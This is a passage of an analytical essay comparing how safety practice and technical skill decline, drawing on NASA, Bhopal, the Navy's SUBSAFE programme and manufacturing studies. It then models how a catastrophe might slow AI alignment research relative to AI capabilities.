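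NASA's ability to fly shuttles held up much better than its safety practice. Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA completed 87 shuttle missions, repaired the Hubble telescope and began building the space station. But the comparison is imperfect, because the cuts that weakened safety practice also deprived NASA of experienced engineers and much of its in-house technical knowledge.

Those 87 safe flights also made the danger hard to see. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about one in 57. If the risk was always that high, NASA still had about a one in five chance of flying 87 safe flights in a row. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk more than fivefold. It may have done so, but the flight record was weak evidence for it.

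The board's comparison of the accidents is less independent than it seems. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Diane Vaughan wrote most of the chapter containing it. Vaughan, a sociologist, had already explained the Challenger accident by the "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of faults as normal, so she may have been quick to find the same pattern again. The warnings of 1990, 1999 and 2002 don't have this weakness because other people wrote them before the second accident.

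NASA had also seen such a decline before. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the agency had an extensive safety programme with overlapping checks at the time of the Moon landings, but that it had become ineffective by 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that the new vigilance after the Columbia accident "will inevitably dissipate over time".

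### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) puts the immediate deaths at 3,800 or more. Other estimates are as high as 10,000 deaths in the first few days, with 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

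The Bhopal plant had become unprofitable. By 1984 it was running at a quarter of its capacity, and in July local managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale. *The Bhopal disaster 1984* (Eckerman, 2006) describes how the company had been saving money on staff by encouraging early retirement, laying off 300 temporary workers and moving 150 permanent ones into a pool that filled gaps as they arose. Operating shifts fell from twelve to six and maintenance shifts from six to two.

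Water got into a storage tank of methyl isocyanate and reacted with it, producing heat and pressure until a safety valve opened. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes four safeguards that should have slowed the reaction or dealt with the gas.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the chemical cold so that it would react slowly | Not working |
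| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | Switched off |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water curtain | React with gas that got past the rest | Corroded, and too small for such a large leak |

Union Carbide's investigators confirmed the state of the first three. *The Marxist* (2010), an Indian communist journal, and *The Crime of Union Carbide*, on a campaign website, both quote their report. Neither source is neutral, but the quoted passages are the company's. The refrigeration had been off since June, so the tank was at 15 to 20°C instead of about 0°C. The investigators accepted that a colder tank would have left considerably more time to respond.

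According to the company's report, the scrubber went on standby on 23 October, about six weeks before the leak, but Broughton says it was three weeks before. The liquid in the scrubber was warm the morning after the leak, so it may have neutralised a little of the gas anyway.

The main dispute is about how the water got in. One theory is that it came from pipes that workers were washing. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, lists objections to this theory: the water pressure seems too low, closed valves were in the way, and a connecting pipe was dry at its lowest point two months later. But nobody knows which valves were really open, and the reaction could have forced the water out of the pipe. The rival theory, from a report that Union Carbide commissioned, is that a disgruntled employee connected a hose directly to the tank. Broughton writes that numerous independent sources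 have cast doubt on it. The dispute matters a great deal for deciding who was to blame, but less here, because the safeguards were meant to limit a leak however it started, although even in good order they might not have contained one this large.

Bhopal is only partly an example of safety practices fading, because some good practices may never have existed there. Broughton considers the plant's safety equipment and procedures far below those of its sister plant in West Virginia, and *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes weaknesses in the original design as well as the later cuts. The cuts also removed people who ran the plant, so technical skill probably declined too. But the company would have noticed immediately if the plant had stopped producing pesticide, while it could leave the refrigeration off for five months without any visible result.

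The West Virginia plant had better standards, but it wasn't safe either. It paused production because of Bhopal, and shortly after it restarted in 1985, a leak of another chemical sent about 100 people to hospital.

### How the US Navy kept its submarines safe

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best guess at the cause. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During the submarine's last maintenance, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new technique and found 14 per cent below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were faulty. One or more joints probably burst, and the spray shut down the reactor. The system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks then failed, probably because ice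 had blocked it.

Within two months the Navy had started a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It deals only with keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface. Other programmes cover fires, weapons and reactors.

A Navy submarine needs a SUBSAFE certificate before it can operate without restrictions. The certificate covers design, materials, construction and testing, and depends entirely on records. For example, whoever does a critical weld has to sign a form stating that it meets the requirements, and the Navy keeps the form for the life of the submarine. If the form is missing, the weld doesn't count towards certification, however good it is. Anyone who later opens a certified part must document the work and show that the part meets the requirements again.

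Auditors check a sample of the work and records for each submarine after construction or major maintenance. They also visit shipyards, engineering offices and the Navy's own headquarters to see whether people follow the rules. One group sets the technical requirements, another manages the submarines' cost and schedule, and a third checks compliance, so a manager who is running late can't simply waive a requirement.

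The headquarters staff involved also have to attend a training session about Thresher every year. They watch a video and listen to two minutes of sound from a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on new submarines' trials, which gives them a personal reason to care about the welds.

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which wasn't certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. Orzalli, a former chairman of the committee that oversees SUBSAFE, wrote that no certified submarine was lost in the programme's first 50 years. SUBSAFE doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the earlier figure includes the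 primitive submarines of the First World War period.

The Navy's safety practice still faded. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had started to treat firm standards as goals. This was about 20 years after the loss of Thresher, not much longer than the interval between NASA's two accidents. The Navy found the problem without losing another submarine because it had ordered a review in 1984 and its auditors were already looking at records and parts. The loss of Challenger then added to the urgency.

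The Navy taught the lessons of the Challenger accident more systematically than NASA did. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the office in charge of the Navy's reactors had taught them to more than 5,000 people since 1996, and senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session. The same office records the reason for every technical requirement, and its directors each serve at least eight years. Both practices help because a newcomer who doesn't know why a written rule exists may see no harm in dropping it.

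SUBSAFE suggests that an organisation can write down much of its safety practice and maintain it for decades, as long as somebody pays for the audits and training. Doing the same for AI would be harder. Engineers know what a sound weld looks like and can test it at depth, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a very capable model is aligned.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. A valve had stuck in much the same way 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there worked out what was wrong in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

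Before the end of the year, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies, who read the records and watch people work. The institute grades each plant and reports the result to the company's chief executive, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance costs. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another meltdown anywhere in the country could have ended the industry.

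Emergency shutdowns became much less common over the following decade, and no American power reactor has melted down since. The government regulator tightened its rules at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the shared inspections. The inspections didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the water.

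### How fast does production skill fade?

None of these cases includes a rate of loss for technical skill, but studies of manufacturing do. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records of the hours worked on each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984.

Workers get faster with practice, so each plane normally takes fewer hours to build than the one before. This was true of Lockheed's TriStar up to the 112th plane, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first, but then the hours went up again. Airlines' demand for new planes was uneven, and Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 a year. The company laid people off when output fell, and many of the replacements it hired when output recovered had to learn the work from the beginning.

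Benkard described this with an equation for the company's stock of experience:

*E*(*t*) = *δ* × *E*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1)

*E*(*t*) is experience in month *t*, *q* is the number of planes finished in a month, and *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The best estimate of *δ* was 0.96, which means that 39 per cent of the experience is lost over a year (1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39).

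Benkard also estimated that doubling experience reduces the hours needed to build a plane by 35 to 40 per cent. Together, the two figures imply that after a year without production, a plane would take roughly 40 per cent more hours to build than before. Experience was also quite specific to the model, and only about 70 per cent of it carried over when Lockheed introduced a slightly shorter version of the same aircraft.

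Technical skill can therefore fade very fast. The TriStar's rate of 39 per cent a year is high, though it may be an extreme case, because aircraft workers repeat some tasks only rarely and union rules meant that one vacancy could move as many as ten people into new jobs. NASA and the Navy went 17 to 20 years before the decline in their safety practice became obvious, but that doesn't necessarily mean safety practice lasts longer.

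That would be a mistake, because those figures show when people found the problem, not when it began. The government's audit office was already criticising NASA's new safety organisation in 1990, two years after shuttle flights resumed. Lockheed counted the hours worked on every plane, but nobody has an equivalent yearly figure for safety practice at NASA or in Bhopal. There is no good evidence about whether safety practices fade faster than technical skill.

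### Why failing safety goes unseen

The two kinds of failure differ much more in how soon people notice them. If a factory loses some of its skill, the next product takes longer to make, costs more or doesn't work. The staff making Fogbank knew something was wrong once they tested the final batches. In AI, a team that forgot how to train good models would see it in the test scores.

Safety practice has no such regular output. Suppose an organisation becomes careless and the risk of disaster doubles from 1 in 200 flights to 1 in 100. The chance of 87 flights without a disaster falls from 65 to 42 per cent. After 87 safe flights, the organisation would have only slight evidence that it was still careful, but might easily conclude that its old precautions had been excessive.

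Warning signs usually appear, such as the eroded O-rings, but they are easy to misread when no accident follows. Incentives make this worse. A manager who cuts a safety check saves money this month, while the harm may come years later and fall on somebody else. Cutting production staff, by contrast, soon leads to customer complaints.

So even if both kinds of skill faded at the same speed, people would repair their technical skills and neglect their safety practices. This supports the argument about AI better than any claim that safety knowledge is unusually fragile does. A possible remedy is to check safety practices directly, as the Navy's auditors do, instead of waiting for accidents. But audits need trained people and money, and survivors of a catastrophe would be short of both.

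### How much can a few accidents prove?

Inquiries mostly study organisations that have had accidents, which makes carelessness look more common than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 organisations, half are careful and half are careless. Over 20 years, each careful one has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster and each careless one has a 10 per cent chance. On average, six will have a disaster, five of them careless. Someone who read only the reports on those six would think that almost every organisation was careless. They would also learn nothing about the 45 careless organisations that had no disaster, or the 49 careful ones whose practices might be worth learning from.

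Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators know which warning mattered, while engineers at the time had many others to worry about. The Columbia board acknowledged this when it discussed the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette. Unlike people playing Russian roulette, who know they might die, NASA's managers sincerely thought the risk was small.

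A few well-documented cases show that safety practice can fade before technical skill does. NASA kept flying while its safety practice declined, even though it had detailed written advice on how to prevent this. These cases can't establish that safety usually declines first, and the submarine and nuclear industries are reasons to doubt it. None of these organisations had lost its experts in a catastrophe. Their problems came mostly from budgets, schedules and long runs of success. Survivors of a nuclear war might be under even more pressure to cut corners, or they might be unusually careful because they had just seen the damage technology can do.

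Each accident also left people alive who could learn from it. After losing one submarine, the Navy started SUBSAFE to make the others safer. If the first serious failure of a powerful AI system were bad enough, there might be no chance to start a similar programme.

A better test would follow many organisations for decades, including those that never had an accident, and measure both their production and their safety practice every year. The Navy's audit files might allow part of this, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

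## In which catastrophes would alignment lose more?

Whether a catastrophe sets alignment back more than capabilities depends on whether it mainly removes researchers or destroys facilities. The Nazi dismissals removed scientists from German universities but left the buildings standing, and the affected departments were still behind in 1980. A war over Taiwan could do the opposite to AI, destroying chip factories while researchers in California and London kept working. A simple model helps distinguish the two cases, though its inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured them.

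A field recovers only when its slowest necessary input does. To make new models as good as the old ones, people need both chips and skill. To do alignment research as well as before, they need skill and working models to study. So:

capabilities recovery time = max(chips, capabilities skill)

alignment recovery time = max(safety skill, access to working models)

Here "max" means the larger of the two. If chips take eight years to return and skill takes two, capabilities take eight years to recover, and training engineers faster saves no time.

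If a model's weights and some AI chips survive, somebody can run the model the day after the disaster. Alignment researchers then have something to study immediately, but everyone else also has a powerful AI system, just when the fewest specialists are around to check what people do with it.

### How easily does a speciality disappear?

Suppose each person has a 20 per cent chance of remaining in the field after the disaster, independently of everyone else. A speciality of five people then has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of losing everyone, while a speciality of 50 has about a 0.001 per cent chance (0.8⁵⁰). But if everyone in the speciality works in one office, and either all remain or none do, the chance of losing everyone is 80 per cent for both sizes.

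AI safety has both small and large specialities. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many full-time staff work on most of the field's research agendas (about 70, according to the review's *Methodology*). At least 18 agendas had ten people or fewer. The learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of what it means for an AI and a person to be aligned, had three. More than 100 people worked on testing what models can do, and more than 100 on attacking models to find their weaknesses. If each of the 18 small agendas had five people, and each person's survival was independent of the others', about six agendas would lose all their people. With ten people each, about two would.

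These staff numbers are rough because the reviewers used only public information and some people work on several agendas. A few of the figures are also already out of date. The reviewers estimated that at most ten people worked on Bengio's "Scientist AI" agenda, but that was before Canada and Germany committed their money to LawZero.

A speciality whose experts all die may not be gone for good, because outsiders can sometimes take over the work they left. Software developers describe a similar risk with the truck factor, which *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) defines as the smallest number of developers who would have to quit, or be hit by a truck, before a project got into serious trouble. For *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), researchers identified the key developers of popular projects and asked people on those projects whether losing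 them would cause trouble. Developers of 24 projects agreed that it would, while developers of 27 disagreed, and 21 of those 27 explained that others could take over.

That is mildly encouraging for safety research, much of which is also code. But most of these developers were guessing about an event that hadn't happened. Among the few projects that had lost their key people, one was almost inactive and two had survived.

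### How long does regrowth take?

If a share *f* of a field survives and its numbers double every *d* years, the time to return to full size is

*T* = *d* × log₂(1/*f*)

If a fifth of the field survives and the field doubles every two years, it takes 2 × log₂(5), or about 4.6, years to return to its original size. A field of 100 people would fall to 20, then grow to 40 after two years, 80 after four, and 100 about eight months later.

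A doubling every two years would be faster than AI safety has grown in peacetime. By the headcount described earlier, technical safety's most recent doubling took three years, and at that rate recovery would take 7.0 years. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year, which would mean a doubling every 3.8 years and a recovery time of 8.8 years. But peacetime growth also depended on how many people donors wanted to pay for, so it doesn't limit how fast survivors could teach if they tried.

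The field's headcount would also be easier to restore than its experience. After 4.6 years of such growth, most people in the field would have joined since the disaster. If some kinds of safety judgement take ten years to learn, as nuclear weapons design does, these newcomers would still be years from acquiring them.

The formula also assumes that even a few survivors can teach. *Human major transitions from the perspective of distributed adaptations* gives reasons to doubt this. A learner may need several teachers for one skill, because no single teacher produces enough examples or because beginners and advanced students need different kinds of help. Experts often can't recall the steps they took to learn a skill, yet they may be the only people who can teach its final stages. If too few experts survive, a speciality might keep shrinking after the disaster is over.

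*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) proposed a model of such a decline to explain why the people of Tasmania lost a series of valuable skills over about 8,000 years. In this model, learners copy the most skilled person they can find. Most end up slightly worse than their teacher, but occasionally someone does better. In a large population, these improvements are common enough to make up for the copying errors. In a small one they are too rare, and complex skills get worse from one generation to the next. AI researchers can at least write things down, and a decline this slow would hardly matter over ten years, but a few survivors may still be unable to maintain a skill, let alone rebuild it.

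### Four catastrophes

Comparing the two fields also requires a figure for capabilities skill. Suppose a fifth of capabilities researchers survive too, but their numbers double every year because more of their work is written down and more programmers already have related training. They would return to their original number in about 2.3 years. For scattered teams, suppose half of each field soon gets back to work.

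| Catastrophe | Capabilities recover in | Alignment recovers in | First to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lost, computers and factories intact | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | Capabilities |
| Chip plants destroyed, people safe | 1 or 8 years, whenever chips return | No loss | Alignment |
| Both lost, chips back in 1 year | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | Capabilities |
| Both lost, chips back in 8 years | 8 years | 4.6 years | Alignment, if old models still run |
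| Teams scattered but alive, computers intact | 1 year | 2 years | Capabilities |

A very deadly pandemic might **kill many people but leave computers intact**. In the model, alignment then recovers 2.3 years after capabilities, but only because of the assumption that the number of capabilities researchers doubles twice as fast as the number of alignment researchers. If both doubled every two years, the fields would recover together. The model therefore can't show that alignment loses more in this case, since it only converts the claim that safety is harder to teach from documents into a number of years.

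The gap also depends on who survives. With the doubling times above, alignment would recover as quickly as capabilities if about 45 per cent of safety researchers and 20 per cent of capabilities researchers survived. It's easier to imagine safety researchers surviving at the lower rate, since so many of them are in two metropolitan areas. If only a tenth of them survived, alignment would take 6.6 years to recover.

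Alignment would fare best in a catastrophe that destroyed chip plants but spared people. Its researchers would keep their skills, their colleagues and the existing models, while new models would be delayed until there were new chips. Capabilities researchers would also survive and keep looking for ways to get more out of the chips they had, so progress would slow but not stop. Safety researchers would also have to compete for those chips.

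**If both chip production and safety skill are lost**, capabilities recover first only if chip production returns before safety skill does, which would take about 4.6 years. Published estimates for replacing Taiwan's chip output range from 20 months to 15 years or more, so either could recover first. If safety skill grew back only at its recent rate of 20 per cent a year, it would need 8.8 years, and capabilities would recover first even after eight years without chip production.

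Another reason alignment may not recover first after a long chip shortage is that its researchers need working models. If the disaster also destroyed the data centres or the weights, they could do some theory, but most of the field would have to wait for somebody to train a new model, so alignment couldn't recover before capabilities.

Developers could still train new AI models on old chips during the eight years without chip factories. By the earlier estimate, more than half of a large site's chips would still work after five years. That is enough to train a fairly powerful AI model well before capabilities had "recovered" in the recovery model's sense.

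**If teams are scattered but alive**, the damage depends on how many people return. *Myth* (2024), a paper on open-source software, cites a study in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning to it. If safety researchers returned at those rates and the field then doubled every two years, it would regain its former size in 1.7 to 3.0 years. However, volunteers who lost interest in a project are a questionable proxy for refugees, who may badly want to return but be unable to.

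Safety researchers who left OpenAI often regrouped at Anthropic or in new ventures, but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that their discoveries there will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. A disaster could separate researchers from models in the same way. A team that re-formed in Montreal would be no help to a government on another continent that was running an old model with nobody to advise it. If the researchers couldn't find one another for many years, the outcome would be much the same as if most of them had died.

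The model leaves out wartime haste, secrecy and lost funding, any of which could matter more than the quantities it includes. It also leaves out the use of AI models to replace dead specialists, which would shorten the regrowth times, perhaps more for capabilities than for alignment.

### When would a delay help?

So far "recovery" has meant getting back to the level of 2026. That isn't enough for alignment, because the problem wasn't solved in 2026. The survivors also have to solve it before somebody builds AI powerful enough to need it, and a disaster that delays such AI might give them more time.

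To show why time matters so much, the alignment researcher Nate Soares supposes in *a note about differential technological development* that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that can be done at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work, however many people join in. He has in mind work like Einstein's on general relativity, where somebody has to spend years finding the right concepts before anyone else can use them.

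If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the four long pieces. If it arrives two years sooner, there isn't, even if the research that sped it up also completed all 900 of the other person-years. Soares was criticising people who justify advancing capabilities by saying their work helps alignment even more. His model extends easily to disasters, though he wasn't writing about them.

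Suppose powerful AI is 20 years away and each of the four long pieces has 22 years of work left, so alignment will be two years late. Then a catastrophe delays AI by eight years, to 28 years away. If the people doing the long pieces survive and keep working, they finish six years before AI arrives. But suppose one of them dies and nobody can make sense of the notes. A successor needs five years of training and then 25 years to redo that piece from the beginning. That takes 30 years in total, so alignment is two years late, as it would have been without the catastrophe.

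A delay helps only if it is longer than the sequential work that the disaster wipes out. The same disaster does more harm if it comes later, because a researcher 20 years into a 25-year project has more to lose than one who has just begun. Leaving aside all other harm, a disaster that destroyed chip factories but hurt no one would only help alignment. A pandemic that killed researchers and spared the factories would be the worst case, because alignment would lose work without gaining the delay that comes from losing factories.

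The long pieces may also be the easiest to lose. Soares thinks theoretical work is the hardest to divide among many people, while studying how existing models behave is much easier to divide. Most of the tiny agendas in Arb Research's figures are theoretical. If four researchers each held one of the four pieces alone, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that all four survived would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. With ten people on each piece, the chance that every piece kept at least one person would be about 63 per cent.

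This assumes that alignment needs all four. If they were instead rival approaches, any one of which might work, the relevant chance would be that of at least one lone researcher surviving, which is 59 per cent. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argues for dividing alignment among more teams whose approaches wouldn't all fail for the same reason, partly because there may not be enough sequential time for the existing teams. His concern was that ideas might fail, but the same policy would also reduce the damage if researchers died.

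Soares says he invented his numbers, and people who replied to him also questioned the structure behind them. One pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide than mathematics and that technology has often advanced faster in wartime. Another answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers become useful once somebody does. A third thought a rough "craft" of alignment might be enough for AI at about human level, which could then help with the next step. If so, the 25-year pieces might not be necessary, and a delay would be worth much less.

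Some safety work can't begin until there are capable models to study. One reply gave an example from image recognition, where researchers could make little sense of the parts of a small network trained on handwritten digits but could mostly interpret those of a large one trained on photographs. Alignment researchers might learn very little from extra years with only weak models, but survivors who still had the models of 2026 would have plenty to study.

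What people do with the extra years also matters. One objection to the 2013 argument that slow growth helps alignment was that growth gives each researcher more time to think, since a richer society spends fewer hours on everything else. A catastrophe would reduce that time. If researchers had to spend half their working hours growing food, 22 years of sequential research would take 44 years, and an eight-year delay would cover only eight of the 22 added years. Hardship would also slow capabilities work, but by less if an army fed the engineers.

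### Would copying or spreading safety knowledge change the result?

In the model, if both people and factories are lost and chips return within a year, capabilities recover in 2.3 years and alignment in 4.6. Several measures taken before the disaster could narrow that gap, and the model provides a rough estimate of how much each would help.

Better records, test logs and practice exercises might let newcomers learn faster. If the alignment field then doubled every 18 months instead of every two years, it would recover in 3.5 years, still later than capabilities.

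Copies matter more to a speciality that has lost everyone. With no survivors, the formula gives no recovery, however fast people learn. But if a good archive lets one determined newcomer become competent in five years, growing from that one person back to five takes another 4.6 years, and the speciality recovers in just under ten.

An AI company that archived all its internal documents would preserve its training methods along with its safety methods. Survivors might then recover both faster without safety catching up with capabilities.

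If four times as many people had learned the skills before the disaster, the surviving fifth would be 80 per cent of the field's original size and would need only about eight months to make up the rest. A speciality that had grown from five people to 20 would have about a 1 per cent chance of vanishing, down from 33 per cent.

No other change to the inputs has such a large effect, though the measure overstates it by counting a newly trained person as equal to a veteran. It would also be a big expansion. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) reports that the MATS programme has supported several hundred people since 2021, and looks for a larger supply in IT consulting firms. The paper estimates from LinkedIn profiles how many of their staff could do machine-learning research, and describes a work trial of several days given to some firms. Consultants would also be spread over many more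 cities than today's safety researchers. After the disaster, however, they could use much of the same training to build capabilities if somebody paid them to.

If the people in each place survive or die together, and each place has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that the knowledge survives depends on how many places have people who hold it.

| Places where people practise the speciality | Chance of losing it |
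|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Adding people to an existing office doesn't change these figures. Opening a second office helps, but less than one might hope. The offices also have to be exposed to different dangers. If ten offices were in ten capital cities, a nuclear war might destroy them all, and an office in a small town wouldn't be much safer from a pandemic.

How people divide up the work also matters. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* models a population that splits into guilds, each with its own tools and knowledge. The population can then know more, but it is also more likely to lose some of what it knows. Imagine 25 safety researchers spread evenly across five towns, with five people in each of five specialities. Suppose each town independently has an 80 per cent chance of losing all its researchers. If everyone in a town shares one speciality,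 each speciality has an 80 per cent chance of being lost. Having one person from each speciality in every town would reduce that chance to 33 per cent without anyone moving.

When each town houses a single speciality, about one of the five survives, but it is complete and can resume work immediately. When the specialities are mixed across towns, three or four survive on average, but most of those have only one or two people left, and a speciality cut from five people to one takes 4.6 years to regrow. Mixing is still better if rebuilding a missing speciality from an archive would take ten years.

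Spreading people out could also make them less productive before any disaster, but probably not if they stay in touch. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, ran a computer-based experiment in which people and simulated learners invented virtual objects. The most complex inventions came from large populations that were only partly connected. Established German scientists kept publishing after they lost their local colleagues, so a veteran alone in a small town might stay productive enough. A student there would need a supervisor, which is a reason to send people out in pairs.
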